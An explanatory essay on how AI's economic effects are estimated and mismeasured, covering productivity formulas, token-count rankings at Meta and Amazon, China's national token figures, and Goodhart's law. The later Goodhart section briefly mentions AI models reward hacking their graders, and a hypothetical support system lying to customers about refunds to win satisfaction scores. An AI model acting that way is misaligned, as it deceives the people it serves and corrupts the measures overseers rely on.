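The choice of which tasks to count mattered more. Anthropic counted only those that appeared at least 200 times in the million conversations. If it had counted those that appeared at least 15 times, the estimate before allowing for errors would have been about 5 points a year. The stricter cut-off is close to the one that Anthropic's privacy rules had imposed on the smaller sample, but Anthropic also chose it because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8, so the agreement between the two estimates is not independent confirmation.

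*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) gets an even higher figure, 20% over ten years, by multiplying the 19.9% of tasks by a productivity gain of 175.1% and by labour's 57% share of costs. This calculation omits Acemoglu's 23%. It also uses a productivity gain where the theorem requires a cost saving, which cannot exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more per hour makes each unit for about 64% less. Using 64% in the formula lowers the gain to about 7%, and including Acemoglu's 23% as well lowers it to 1.7%.

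Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, set out the assumptions separately. In their middle scenario for 2030, AI can affect 30% of tasks, people use it for 40% of that work, and each use lowers the cost by about 36%, which the formula enters as a logarithm, 0.45. Labour receives 60% of income, so

TFP gain ≈ 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032

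or about 3%. The exact solution of their model is 2.9%.

GDP rises by much more in this scenario, 8.3%, mainly because automation makes it profitable to add capital such as computers. The figures in the paper imply a capital stock about 14% larger than without AI. That extra capital has to be paid for, so the 3% is a better guide to what the economy gains from the same resources.

Korinek and colleagues also describe a modest scenario, with GDP 1.6% higher by 2030, and an extreme one, with GDP 32% higher. According to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026), AI does 4% of the economy's tasks in the modest scenario and 12% in the middle one. In the extreme scenario, it does almost half of today's cognitive work. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios.

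These estimates differ mostly because they rest on different assumptions about how much work people will give to AI and how much each use will save. Acemoglu's figure is based on experiments with the AI tools of 2023, so it is a poor guide to what current models can save. Anthropic's first figure also leaves out future models, but it assumes universal adoption and no failures.

### Where the formula breaks down

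Hulten's theorem becomes less accurate as savings get larger, because a task's share of output changes along with its price. Suppose customer support makes up 5% of output, and its cost falls by 90% while people use the same amount of it. The gain is 4.5%. Support is then about 0.5% of output, so a second 90% cut yields less than 0.5%.

For large savings, economists often use logarithms, as Anthropic did. An 80% saving then counts as 1.61 instead of 0.8. This method is exact if people keep spending the same share of their money on a task as it gets cheaper, but it overstates the gain when other tasks limit how much work gets done.

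A home inspector might spend three hours at each house and two hours writing the report. If AI cuts the writing time by 80%, the job takes 3.4 hours instead of five, and the inspector can do 47% more inspections. The logarithmic formula predicts 90% more because it assumes that additional reports can make up for a shortage of visits. Even if reports took no time, the three hours at the house would limit the increase to 67%.

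Anthropic tested how much such bottlenecks could matter by varying σ, which measures how easily one task can make up for another and which Tadepalli also used for AI research. The 1.8-point estimate assumes a σ of 1. If σ is 0.5, meaning tasks depend heavily on each other, the gain falls to between 0.7 and 0.9 points a year. If σ is 1.5, meaning workers can shift towards the tasks that AI speeds up most, the gain rises to between 2.2 and 2.6 points. Korinek and colleagues use 0.5 but note that published estimates range from below 1 to above 1, so economists don't know which case is closest to the truth.

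The theorem gives no weight to work that nobody did before, because it weights each task by its existing share of output. Someone who applied it to electricity in 1880 could have counted the savings on gas lamps and steam engines but not the value of refrigerators. In Korinek and colleagues' model, new tasks give displaced people work but add no new kind of product. The model does include faster innovation, which adds less than 1% to labour productivity by 2030. Korinek and colleagues think this figure is probably too low, partly because the model leaves out some ways AI could speed up its own development.

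This gap may already matter. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed US executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work*. The executives' answers suggest that the gains from AI come mainly from innovation and higher demand, and less from cutting costs. A formula based on cost savings would miss much of those gains.

### Fifty million pages of translation

A steep fall in price also makes it unclear what a task is worth. Suppose people buy one million pages of translation a year at $50 a page. AI then lowers the price to $0.50, and they buy 50 million a year.

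Total spending falls from $50 million to $25 million, even though people get 50 times as much translation. At the old price, the new volume would be worth $2.5 billion. Neither the drop in spending nor the $2.5 billion figure measures how much better off customers are.

Customers save $49.50 per page on the first million pages, which they would have bought even at $50, for a total of $49.5 million. The other 49 million pages are each worth between $0.50 and $50 to them, since they buy these pages at the lower price but didn't at the higher one. If demand follows a straight line between the two prices, these pages are worth an average of $25.25 each, or $24.75 more than they cost. That adds about $1.21 billion, for a total gain of $1.26 billion. This is the increase in consumer surplus, the value that users get beyond what they pay.

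| Figure | Calculation | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| $25 million | 50 million × $0.50 | What do customers pay now? |
| $49.5 million | 1 million × $49.50 | What do they save on pages they already bought? |
| $1.26 billion | $49.50 × (1 million + 50 million) / 2 | How much do customers gain, if demand is a straight line? |
| $2.5 billion | 50 million × $50 | What would this many pages have cost before? |

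Hulten's formula in its simple form gives the second figure, because it multiplies the old spending of $50 million by a saving of 99%. GDPval's method is similar to the one behind the last figure, because it values AI's work at what a human would have charged, whether or not anyone would have paid that much. This is reasonable for a company that replaces work it already buys, but it can greatly overstate the gain for the economy as a whole.

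The $1.26 billion also depends on the assumed shape of the demand curve, and the two prices and volumes fit other curves equally well. If each 1% price cut raised use by about 0.85% all the way down, the gain would be only $166 million. Choosing between the two curves requires knowing how many pages people would buy at $10 or $20, and there is little evidence of that when a price collapses quickly. Neither figure subtracts what translators lose if they have to take worse-paid work.

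Many AI services are free, so researchers can't work out the surplus from prices and sales. They can instead ask people how much money they would want to go without the product. Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson did this for generative AI in *AI's Overlooked $97 Billion Contribution to the Economy* (2025). On average, users wanted $98 to give it up for a month, which comes to roughly $97 billion a year for 82 million American users. Little of this value appears in GDP because, as Korinek and colleagues note, GDP largely excludes household use of AI.

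The estimate is for 2024, when fewer people used AI and the models were much weaker, so a new survey would probably give a higher total. Such an average can also depend heavily on a few people who name very large sums. Some people may want a lot of money to give up AI only because their rivals would keep it.

### Work that cancels out

Job applications show how this can happen. In an invented example, 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs, and each spends ten hours writing ten applications. Then AI cuts the time each one takes from an hour to six minutes, and everyone sends 100 applications.

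The applicants still spend ten hours each, and 900 of them still don't get a job. Employers now receive 100,000 applications instead of 10,000. At three minutes each, reading them takes 5,000 hours instead of 500. If each application is valued at one hour of human work, AI has produced 100,000 task-hours, but the main measurable effect is that employers spend 4,500 more hours reading.

The additional applications may bring some real benefit, for example if they lead to better matches between people and jobs. But an applicant who went back to sending ten while the others send 100 would risk losing out, so everyone would pay to keep the tool even if they might all be better off without it.

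A scientific paper can be useful in a way that a rival's job application rarely is, but every paper also takes time to sort and read. On October 1, 2026, arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, limited each submitter to two papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, arXiv called the limit a stopgap in response to AI. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more papers with little substance. Times Higher Education reported that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. The limit probably affects only a few very prolific submitters.

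Submitting a paper to arXiv is free, so the submitter doesn't bear the burden it places on moderators and readers. Hulten's theorem assumes that such burdens don't exist. If AI halves the cost of writing a paper, the formula shows a gain even when the additional papers make good research harder to find.

### What the statistics show so far

US productivity outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Single quarters vary a great deal. Over the year to that quarter, productivity rose 2.1%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. That matches the average since 1947, according to Anthropic.

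GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the same quarter. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, attributes this partly to spending on AI infrastructure, with business investment in computers and related equipment rising at a rate of 37.4%. But this spending is on the means to produce AI services, and it would raise GDP in the same way if the finished data centres turned out to be useless, although imported chips are subtracted from the figure.

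Economists disagree about whether gains from using AI are already visible. Imas changed position in March 2026, after a large upward revision of the official data, and now sees signs of gains (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve think the effect on aggregate productivity is still small (*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, 2026). They say the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

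Industry data give Imas's view some support. FRED Blog's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector?* (2026) finds that productivity in that sector has grown much faster than usual since generative AI arrived. Some of this growth may come from selling AI, since companies that make AI models now produce a noticeable share of the software industry's output. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) find that productivity has grown faster in industries that use more AI, but that this explains little of the national increase. The evidence that AI has raised productivity is reasonable for a few industries and weak for the economy as a whole.

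Surveys of companies suggest a reason. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey of nearly 6,000 executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. Baslandze and colleagues found that adoption at US companies was widespread but shallow. The executives they surveyed believed AI had raised productivity by more than the measured gains, much as METR's developers had overestimated the time they saved.

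*Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) cites Danish records showing that adopting chatbots had little effect on workers' earnings or hours. Workers may still be getting more done in the same hours for the same pay, so this is stronger evidence about wages than about output.

Small effects so far don't rule out large ones later. Korinek and colleagues note that current data fit both their modest scenario and the early stage of their extreme one, because the scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027.

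## What happened when companies and governments made token counts a goal?

Gains from AI can take years to show up in a company's accounts, and managers struggle to separate them from the effects of other changes. Token counts are available the same day, which made them attractive in 2026 to technology companies that wanted their staff to use more AI, and to Chinese officials who wanted to show that the country's AI industry was growing.

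### A staff-made ranking at Meta

The best-known ranking was "Claudeonomics", a dashboard that a Meta employee built independently and named after Anthropic's Claude models. *A Meta employee created a dashboard so coworkers can compete* (Munis, 2026) says that it tracked more than 85,000 employees, listed the 250 who used the most tokens and gave them titles such as "Token Legend". The technology news site The Information broke the story in April 2026, reporting that employees had used over 60 trillion tokens in 30 days and that the top user had used 281 billion.

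The average employee therefore used about 700 million tokens in the month, and the top user used about 400 times as many. The top user averaged more than 100,000 tokens a second, which nobody could read or check. Much of it was probably text that AI agents reread at every step of a task.

At the price Munis uses, $5 per million tokens, the month's tokens would have cost $1.4 million for the top user and about $300 million for the whole company. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* puts the company's total at $900 million at Anthropic's list prices. Meta has not published what it paid.

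The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, also collected accounts from people who said agents were using huge numbers of tokens for little result. They said that the people at the top of the ranking were producing throwaway work, which anyone could see by reading those users' prompts. They also blamed some outages on careless AI-written code. These anecdotes are evidence that waste happened, but not of how common it was.

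The ranking came down two days after the story broke. The employee who created it explained in a notice that people had shared the data outside the company. The notice didn't mention cost or waste. Meta told Fortune that it had not asked the employee to remove the ranking.

Staff had reasons to care about this ranking, even though management had not set it up. Meta's head of personnel had told them that "AI-driven impact" would be a "core expectation" in 2026, and The Information reported that the company had a separate official token dashboard for software engineers. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, said that his best engineer spent the equivalent of a salary on tokens and was five to ten times more productive as a result. He said this spending should continue with "no limit."

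Other companies also encouraged employees to use more tokens. OpenAI ranked employees by token use, and its heaviest user consumed 210 billion tokens in one week in March. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that process tokens, said he would be "deeply alarmed" if an engineer earning $500,000 did not use at least $250,000 worth of tokens. 404 Media found teams at Salesforce competing for small trophies.

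### How Amazon's staff inflated their scores

Amazon had an official target for more than 80% of its developers to use AI every week. It also began tracking token use on internal rankings in early 2026, according to The Decoder's *"Tokenmaxxing" spreads at Amazon as employees game internal AI leaderboards*. Amazon expected most teams to release software three times as fast, and at least 25 teams to raise their output tenfold, according to an internal document that People Matters describes.

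One ranking, KiroRank, scored employees on their activity on Kiro, Amazon's AI programming platform. In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that employees were running AI agents on unnecessary tasks to push up their token counts, a practice known as "tokenmaxxing". Ars Technica's *Amazon employees are "tokenmaxxing" due to pressure to use AI tools* (2026) opens with employees describing what their colleagues were doing, so the evidence is partly second-hand.

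Better evidence came when several employees admitted to 404 Media that they themselves had cheated. One had cheated after managers complained that the employee wasn't using AI enough, a complaint that Mediaweek says came in a performance review. Amazon had told staff that tokenmaxxing would not count in their reviews, but Roytburg (2026) reports in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* that several of them worried managers were watching the numbers anyway.

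Amazon shut KiroRank down on May 29. According to Fortune (2026), the company said that an employee had built it, that it was still a test version, and that only some staff used it. Amazon's announcement said the ranking had achieved its goal of encouraging people to use AI. Senior vice-president Dave Treadwell told staff, "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI". The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks* adds that Treadwell acknowledged the extra costs.

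The confessions and Treadwell's message leave little doubt that some employees inflated their scores. It is not known how many did so or what share of Amazon's tokens they wasted.

### The bills arrive

By July the enthusiasm had faded. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), Jue Wang of the consultancy Bain says clients' token costs had been doubling almost every other month. Wang gives the example of a company whose 20,000 developers each use $200 of tokens a month, for a total of $4 million. If that bill doubled every two months, it would reach $256 million a month after a year.

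Some of the spending went on expensive models for easy jobs. Wang complains that many people used Claude Opus, one of Anthropic's more capable models, even to write emails. Companies began looking for software that sends easy requests to cheaper models. According to the Miami Herald, Microsoft cancelled licences for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in one division because of the cost. Microsoft moved those engineers to its own GitHub Copilot, so it had more than one reason to switch.

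ABC News reports that costs rose without a similar rise in productivity. The evidence on costs is good because they appear on companies' bills, but the evidence on productivity is mostly opinion from executives and advisers, some of whom sell competing products. Few companies had measured what their staff produced before and after, so some of the extra tokens may have been worth their cost.

The token bill also leaves out colleagues' time. Shopify's chief executive, Toby Lütke, complained of "slop grenades", meaning AI-generated emails and code that other people have to review.

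### Amazon's October guidance

On October 27, 2026, Amazon published new guidance for its software engineers. Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop ‘tokenmaxxing’ to look productive* summarizes it as "usage is not the goal". *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) introduces the guidance, which warns against treating token use as a target but doesn't abandon the numbers.

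*Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (Tilo, 2026) gives the fullest account. In a memo, Amazon's engineering leaders call token counts and similar measures "deeply flawed" and say that tokenmaxxing conflicts with the company's principle of frugality. They say they had relied on these measures because long-term results come late and are hard to isolate. They also say that the measures have correlated well with the results that matter, and that engineers may reasonably use them, with care, when thinking about their careers and their organization's performance. They don't say whether the numbers count in formal reviews or promotions.

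The correlation doesn't show that using more tokens made teams deliver more. Strong teams may have adopted AI first, or AI may suit some projects better than others. Either way, heavy users would deliver more even if the tokens contributed little. Some of Amazon's output measures, such as the number of code changes, also tend to rise when AI writes more code, whether or not anyone needs that code.

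A trial could distinguish between these explanations. Amazon could randomly choose half its teams to have a token ranking for three months, then compare what the two groups had delivered a year later. Without a trial, we can tell from Amazon's experience that a ranking led some people to cheat, but not whether it made the rest more or less productive.

The memo's advice to managers is more useful than its defence of the numbers. It says they should look at the lightest users, around the 10th percentile, to find out why AI isn't helping them, and at the heaviest, around the 90th, to check whether their deliveries have risen to match. It also says an engineer whose work doesn't benefit from current tools should document why, and calls this "a finding, not a failing" (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Managers can use token counts this way to decide whom to talk to, while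 still making the judgement themselves.

Amazon has also adopted a measure called "normalised deployments", which Tilo describes as tracking engineers who regularly use AI to write useful code. This measure should be harder to inflate by running an agent all night for no purpose, although someone still has to decide what counts as useful.

### The lawsuit over Meta's lay-offs

A lawsuit alleges that Meta used token counts to help decide whom to lay off. In April 2026 Meta announced that it would cut about 8,000 jobs, roughly 10% of its workforce. Twenty-six of the employees it had selected sued in July. Ars Technica's *Lawsuit claims Meta's layoff decisions were made by AI, not humans* (2026) quotes their complaint, which lists "AI-token-usage dashboards" among the systems that Meta allegedly used to score and rank staff. The complaint also lists records of keystrokes and other activity.

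The plaintiffs have disabilities or had taken medical or family leave. They say the systems kept measuring people during leave, which lowered those people's scores. For example, someone who uses 100 million tokens a month but takes three months' leave will have used 300 million after six months, while a colleague who works at the same rate throughout will have used 600 million. Dividing by months worked would remove the difference.

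Meta denies using the numbers in this way. *Judge won't block Meta layoffs over AI discrimination claims* (Sellers, 2026) describes a sworn statement in which a Meta personnel director said business leaders chose whom to lay off using criteria such as job level, past performance ratings, tenure and location. Meta also denies basing performance reviews on AI usage, according to *Meta employees' lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (Wiessner). If so, AI usage could not have affected the layoffs indirectly through the ratings.

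In July, Judge William Orrick refused to halt the lay-offs, without deciding which side's account of the facts was correct. He found that the case raised "serious questions" but that the plaintiffs had no evidence to rebut Meta's account, since "they were not in the rooms where it happened". A hearing on a longer-lasting order was set for August 24. The employees had agreed to settle disputes with Meta in private arbitration, so the public may never learn how the company used its dashboards.

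### China's daily token count

Chinese officials publish a token count for the whole country. *‘Token economy’ emerging as AI use soars in China, experts tell conference* (Jiang, 2026) reports the figures up to March 2026, and *China rolls out "token factories" to drive AI economy* (Xinhua, 2026) reports the June figure. The last column shows each figure divided by a population of 1.4 billion.

| Date | Tokens per day | Tokens per person per day |
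|---|---|---|
| Start of 2024 | about 100 billion | about 70 |
| End of 2025 | 100 trillion | about 70,000 |
| March 2026 | over 140 trillion | about 100,000 |
| June 2026 | over 500 trillion | about 360,000 |

On July 15 the government's press office held a briefing on the economy in the first half of the year. Daily use of "hundreds of trillions" of tokens was one of the highlights, according to 人民邮电报's *Token经济加速起势 彰显智能经济新活力* (2026), an article in a telecoms industry newspaper.

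The figure is good evidence that Chinese data centres are processing far more text. TechNode's *China’s daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026) points out that it measures processing, not the number of users. It doesn't measure the number of tasks either. Shijie Wang, in *The PRC’s Token Economy Takes Shape*, cites a Chinese estimate that an AI agent uses 10 to 100 times as many tokens on a task as an ordinary chatbot session. Wang also describes a nationwide craze for leaving OpenClaw, an open-source agent, running continuously.

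Agents could account for the whole increase between March and June. Suppose everyone used chatbots in March, and by June some of those sessions had become agent tasks while the total number of tasks stayed the same. If an agent task uses 100 times as many tokens as a chatbot session, switching 2.6% of the sessions would multiply the national total by 3.6. If it uses ten times as many, about 29% would have to switch. People were probably also doing more with AI, but we can't tell from the token count how much more.

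In Meta's ranking, employees averaged about 23.5 million tokens a day, 235 times China's average per person in March. Few people would conclude that they got 235 times as much useful work out of AI.

Technical improvements can also lower a token total. For example, software changes let GPT-5.6 Sol score higher with far fewer tokens. A similar improvement across China would look like a slump unless people used AI for more things.

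### Who sets the goals in China

The National Data Administration, a central government agency, has done the most to make the token an official unit. In March 2026 its director, Liu Liehong, announced the Chinese word for token, *ciyuan*, and called tokens "settlement units" that can be measured, priced and traded. In May the agency added the "token economy" to its work programme. In June it told industry to explore trading tokens and valuing data in tokens, although Shijie Wang describes the wording as tentative.

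City and provincial governments have made more concrete plans. In late September Beijing's city government published an action plan for 2026 to 2028 that calls for world-class "token factories", data centres that sell tokens directly instead of renting out chips. The city's first can produce up to 1.4 trillion tokens a day, about 0.3% of the national total in June. Inner Mongolia has opened a platform for trading tokens, and Anhui province encourages banks to offer "token loans". The three big state telecoms companies sell token packages much as they sell mobile data.

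These are goals for capacity, markets and standards. The reports on them mention no national quota for token use, so China's case is milder than a ranking in which every extra token improves someone's position. The reports also don't describe anyone inflating the national figure.

Inflating the token count would be expensive as long as users pay for their own tokens. An Amazon employee could leave an agent running all night at the company's expense, but a business that did the same would have to pay for it. This protection is weaker where employers hand out free tokens and then rank their staff. *当 Token 成为绩效，员工被赶进了新赛马场* (2026), an opinion piece from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, describes one company that does this and others whose staff pay for AI themselves, sometimes 2,000 yuan (roughly $300) a month. Both accounts come from a friend of the writer, so they don't show how common either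 practice is.

### Calls for a measure of quality

Xinhua compares *ciyuan* (tokens) with kilowatt-hours, which do the same work whichever power station supplies them. But a token from a weak model may be useless for a task that a token from a strong one would help to solve.

Beijing's plan aims for "high-quality tokens", but the main measures it proposes are throughput, the wait before the first token arrives, the data centre's energy overhead, and the cache hit rate (how often the system can reuse earlier processing). These all describe how well the data centre runs, so it could do well on every one while its model gave wrong answers.

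Some Chinese commentators want to go further. Liu Yong, who heads a finance institute in Beijing, told Xinhua that the quality and efficiency of producing "effective tokens" is what matters now. The telecoms newspaper 人民邮电报 complains that the industry has no uniform standard for measuring and pricing tokens, and calls for an industry yardstick for high-quality tokens that would cover the service's intelligence, stability and security.

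Official standards are under discussion, and Shijie Wang expects government buyers and state-owned companies to use them as their benchmarks in practice. The standards could therefore change what suppliers offer if they tested whether answers were correct. If they tested only speed, they would reward faster suppliers regardless of answer quality.

### The case for counting tokens

Token counts are easier to collect and verify than most alternatives, because suppliers record them automatically for billing and an auditor can check them against invoices. Hours saved, for example, have to be estimated, and the developers in METR's first trial got that kind of estimate wrong.

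Token counts also help with planning. A government deciding how many power lines and data centres to build needs to know how much processing people are paying for, even if some of it is wasted.

Gil Luria, a technology analyst at the brokerage D.A. Davidson, gives the best argument for rewarding AI use at work. Luria told Roytburg that people are rigid in how they do things, and that most won't try something new without an incentive. An employee who has never used an AI agent can't know whether it would help, so some waste may be justified to find out.

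This supports a modest goal better than a ranking. A developer can meet Amazon's weekly target with a single use and gains nothing from a second. Cheating costs only a few cents. In a ranking, each person has to outdo the others, so no amount of use is enough. The reports from Amazon worried Luria, who said that people who are told they will succeed by using more of a resource will of course use more of it.

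The argument from learning also expires. Once employees know what the tools can do, a reward for using more tokens teaches them little.

### Shares of the world's computing power

Other proposals set goals for the capacity to produce tokens. The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants to raise Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15% by 2030 (EUbusiness, *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy*, November 2026). Gross Domestic Intelligence, the proposed American total, also measures capacity.

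Capacity is harder to fake than token use, because someone has to buy the chips and connect them to the grid. But a region could meet its capacity goal even if few of its companies use AI well, or if it rents most of its machines to customers elsewhere.

The computing capacity needed to reach a target share also depends on how much everyone else builds. Suppose a region has 5% of the world's capacity and wants 15%. If world capacity grows tenfold, the region will need 30 times its present capacity. If the rest of the world stops building, it will need about 3.4 times. Its hospitals and factories could need the same amount of computing in both cases.

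Governments still have reasons to want a share. Data centres take years to build, so a government that waits for proof of demand may have to rent computing power abroad, on terms that other countries can change. Security of supply can therefore justify some spare capacity. The envoy's plan also proposes concentrating on sectors such as health, manufacturing and robotics, where Europe could check whether the extra computing power was producing anything people wanted.

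## Why does a proxy fail when it is optimized?

Some of Amazon's staff inflated their token counts on purpose, but a proxy can also fail when everyone involved is honest. The economist Charles Goodhart saw this happen in monetary policy. In the 1970s central banks began setting targets for money supply growth because it had moved fairly predictably with the rest of the economy, but the relationships then broke down. The blog post *goodharts law* (2018) reproduces Goodhart's recollection that the breakdowns seemed most extreme for the measures central banks had chosen as targets. One reason, according to a University of Cambridge page on Goodhart's law, is that financial institutions can easily invent new types of financial assets.

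At a conference in Sydney in 1975, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant it as an offhand joke. The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*).

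The psychologist Donald Campbell had made a broader claim a year before Goodhart, in a talk later published as *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976). He argued that the more people use a number for social decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". In one of his examples, a school programme in Texarkana paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test, and the contractors taught the answers to questions on that test.

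Goodhart claims that a proxy stops being informative when it is optimized, and Campbell adds that the work being measured also gets worse. Both happen when a support desk closes tickets early. The number of closed tickets no longer shows how many faults the desk has fixed, and customers have to write in again.

### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four kinds of failure that occur when a proxy is optimized: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

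Regressional failure happens because a high score is partly luck. Suppose the support desk tries out 1,000 versions of the instructions it gives its AI system, testing each on about 100 tickets. The versions' true resolution rates average 60%, with a typical spread (standard deviation) of 5 percentage points. A test on 100 tickets has a random error of about the same size. One version scores 80%. If the true rates and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the bell curve, then

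expected true rate = average + (score − average) × *V* / (*V* + *E*)

where *V* is the variance of the true rates (the standard deviation squared) and *E* is the variance of the errors. Here both are 25, so the expected true rate is 70%. Half of the 20-point lead is luck. With nine times as many tickets per test, the error would shrink to a third of its size and 90% of such a lead would be real.

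This is the mildest of the four failures. The version with the highest score is still the best choice, and the company can use the formula to correct its expectations, which is why *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this form as the easiest to beat. Searching harder also keeps helping, though slowly. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) calculates that the lead of the best of *N* candidates grows roughly in proportion to √(2 ln *N*), while the genuine share of that lead stays the same. By this formula, testing a million versions instead of 1,000 would increase both the lead and the genuine gain by about 40%, which contradicts the paper's conclusion that stronger optimization does not help.

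Extremal failure happens when optimization pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone has observed it. A company might find that AI-written programs with 50 automated tests have fewer bugs than programs with ten. If it then picks whichever program has the most tests, it may get one with 20,000 near-copies of the same test. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a wind gauge that reads too low above the speeds it was built for. Past data don't show the problem, because nobody had a reason to write 20,000 tests before programs were chosen by their number of tests.

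In causal failure, someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be longer and better, so a model that scores answers may learn to favour length. Optimizing for its scores then produces longer answers that are no better. The correlation Amazon reported between token counts and results may have the same weakness.

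Adversarial failure happens when people game the proxy to serve their own goals, like the employees who ran agents on pointless tasks to climb a token ranking. A supplier that knows its customers compare closure rates can also tune its system to close doubtful tickets. AI models can exploit whatever grades them too, which researchers call reward hacking.

*A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarizes the research as showing that the gap between proxy and goal widens with optimization pressure and is a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends. This is right when the gap comes from luck, extreme values or mistaken causes. But intentions matter when people game a measure, so one that works well among colleagues can fail once a supplier's revenue depends on it.

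### When a few errors are enormous

The errors in the support desk's scores were harmless because they followed a normal distribution, in which very large errors almost never occur. Now suppose the desk tests 100,000 versions, and one in 10,000 triggers a logging bug that records every ticket as resolved. About ten versions will score 100%, although their true resolution rates are no better than average.

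If the company takes the top 10% of the 10,000 versions by score, the ten faulty ones barely affect the group's average true rate, which is about 66%. If it takes only the top ten, all of them are faulty, and their true rate is about 60%, the same as if it had chosen at random.

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values are much more common than under a bell curve. When errors are normally distributed, a very high score usually reflects both real quality and some luck, because luck alone would be far less likely to produce it. When errors are heavy-tailed, the most likely explanation for such a score is a single enormous error. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proved that if errors are independent of true value and have a sufficiently heavier tail than true value does, raising the required score eventually brings the expected true value back down to the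 ordinary average. If the errors have a light enough tail and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value keeps rising.

You can't tell which case applies from an ordinary correlation. El-Mhamdi and Hoang consider proxies that correlate with the goal at 0.99. Their approximate formula implies that such a proxy remains informative among the top one in 50 billion candidates if the errors are normal, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, they suggest selecting no fewer than the top 14%. For heavy-tailed errors, the limit at a correlation of 0.9 is the top 49%, and safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. These are rules of thumb, and the exact limits depend on the distributions.

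Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores from two publicly available reward models, which rate answers to help train language models, and the scores appeared to be light-tailed. That is mildly reassuring, but the guarantee for light tails also requires errors to be independent of true value, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't. For example, a customer support system might get perfect satisfaction scores that day by falsely telling customers that their refunds are on the way. The error is then largest where the service is worst, so choosing by score could be worse than choosing at random.

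Heavy tails can also make a proxy more reliable. A commenter on the forum post *how much do you believe your results* points out that if the best option is ten standard deviations better than the average, normal testing errors will hardly affect the estimate of its quality. A company whose best AI project is worth a hundred times its typical one can probably identify that project with a fairly crude measure.

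### Rewarding one task among several

A measure can be perfectly accurate and still cover only part of a job. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) showed in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* that an employer may then do better by paying a fixed wage than by rewarding the part it can measure.

One of their cases is a builder renovating a house. The homeowner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice. The builder draws on the same pool of effort for both, and will do some work without a bonus. A job done with no care is worthless to the homeowner.

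For a fixed fee, the builder is willing to divide effort between speed and care as the homeowner asks. With any bonus for speed, the builder earns more from an hour spent on speed than from an hour spent on care, so the builder puts all the effort into speed and the job becomes worthless. The best bonus is therefore zero, however accurately the homeowner can measure speed.

The result is this extreme because the builder doesn't care how the effort is divided and can move it freely between tasks. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the best bonus is larger when one task makes the other easier. For example, writing good tests for AI-generated code may help an engineer release the next version sooner, so a bonus for releases would do less harm to testing.

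They also suggest ways to keep some incentives. An employer can put the measurable tasks into one job and the rest into another, then offer a strong bonus only in the first. For example, a software company could pay one team by the number of AI-written changes it delivers and give a separate team a fixed salary to review them. An employer can also monitor quality directly, as factories that pay workers by the piece often do. Both options cost money, which a company should subtract from what it gains from the bonus.

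### What happens to the things a measure omits

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, proved a similar result for an AI system that optimizes an incomplete objective. People in their model value several attributes of the world, and the system's proxy includes only some of them. The main assumptions are:

- Every attribute uses up a shared, limited resource, so once the limit is reached, raising one attribute means lowering another.
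- Each attribute has a minimum below which it can't fall.
- The proxy rises with every attribute it includes and ignores the others.
- The system goes on optimizing until the proxy can rise no further.

If the optimization converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends up at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute the proxy includes, and get a higher proxy score. The proxy score would therefore not yet be at its maximum.

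For example, a company that uses AI to write reports might divide up to 10 units of effort between throughput, meaning the number of reports, and checking. The value of the work is throughput multiplied by checking, since reports are useless if none are checked, and checking is useless if there are no reports. The company uses throughput as its proxy for value.

| Throughput (the proxy) | Checking | Value |
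|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 |
| 8 | 2 | 16 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

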